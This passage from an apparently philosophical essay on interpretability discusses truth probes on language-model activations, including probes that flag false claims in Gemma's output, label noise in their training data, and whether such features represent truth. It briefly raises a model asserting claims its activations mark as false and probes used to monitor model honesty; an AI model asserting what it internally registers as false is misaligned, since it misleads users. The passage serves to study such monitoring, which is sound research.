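The candidates are harder to separate when the label is abstract. Garg's probes for truth misclassified about 3% of the statements about Spanish translations. These errors could come from the network or from the probe, and prompting the network to judge each statement is one way to sort them. When the probe has classed a false statement as true and the network also answers that it is true, the feature may have misrepresented the statement. If the network answers that it is false, the probe has probably misread the activations, or the network's answer depends on something else. Correcting the feature and checking whether the answer changes would give better evidence.

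The company Goodfire has trained probes to find false claims in text that Gemma, one of Google's language models, has just written. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma generates a correction or a retraction. Another model, Gemini 2.5, labelled the training data using web search, so the probes could learn its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 claims are false and that Gemini mislabels 2% of the true claims and 2% of the false ones. It will label 98 false claims and 18 true ones as false. A probe that matched these labels perfectly would appear to make no errors when tested against them, but about 16% of the claims it flagged would be true.

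A correct flag is also puzzling, because Gemma made the claim even though its activations carried information that the claim was false. Perhaps Gemma did not use this information when it wrote the claim, or perhaps the probe detects something that correlates with falsehood, such as uncertainty. Researchers could test the second explanation with obscure truths and popular misconceptions. A probe for uncertainty would tend to flag the obscure truths and miss the misconceptions, while a probe for falsehood would do the opposite.

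Even if a probe passed this test, the theories would disagree about whether the feature it found represents truth. If the Spanish word for "dog" changed tomorrow, a statement about that word could become false, but the same text would still produce the same activations in an existing network. The statement's truth does not cause the network's response, so on Neander's theory the feature cannot represent truth. A consumer-based theory allows the feature to represent truth, provided that training kept it because it led to true answers. On that theory, the feature's representation would become false when the statement did, although nothing in the network had changed.
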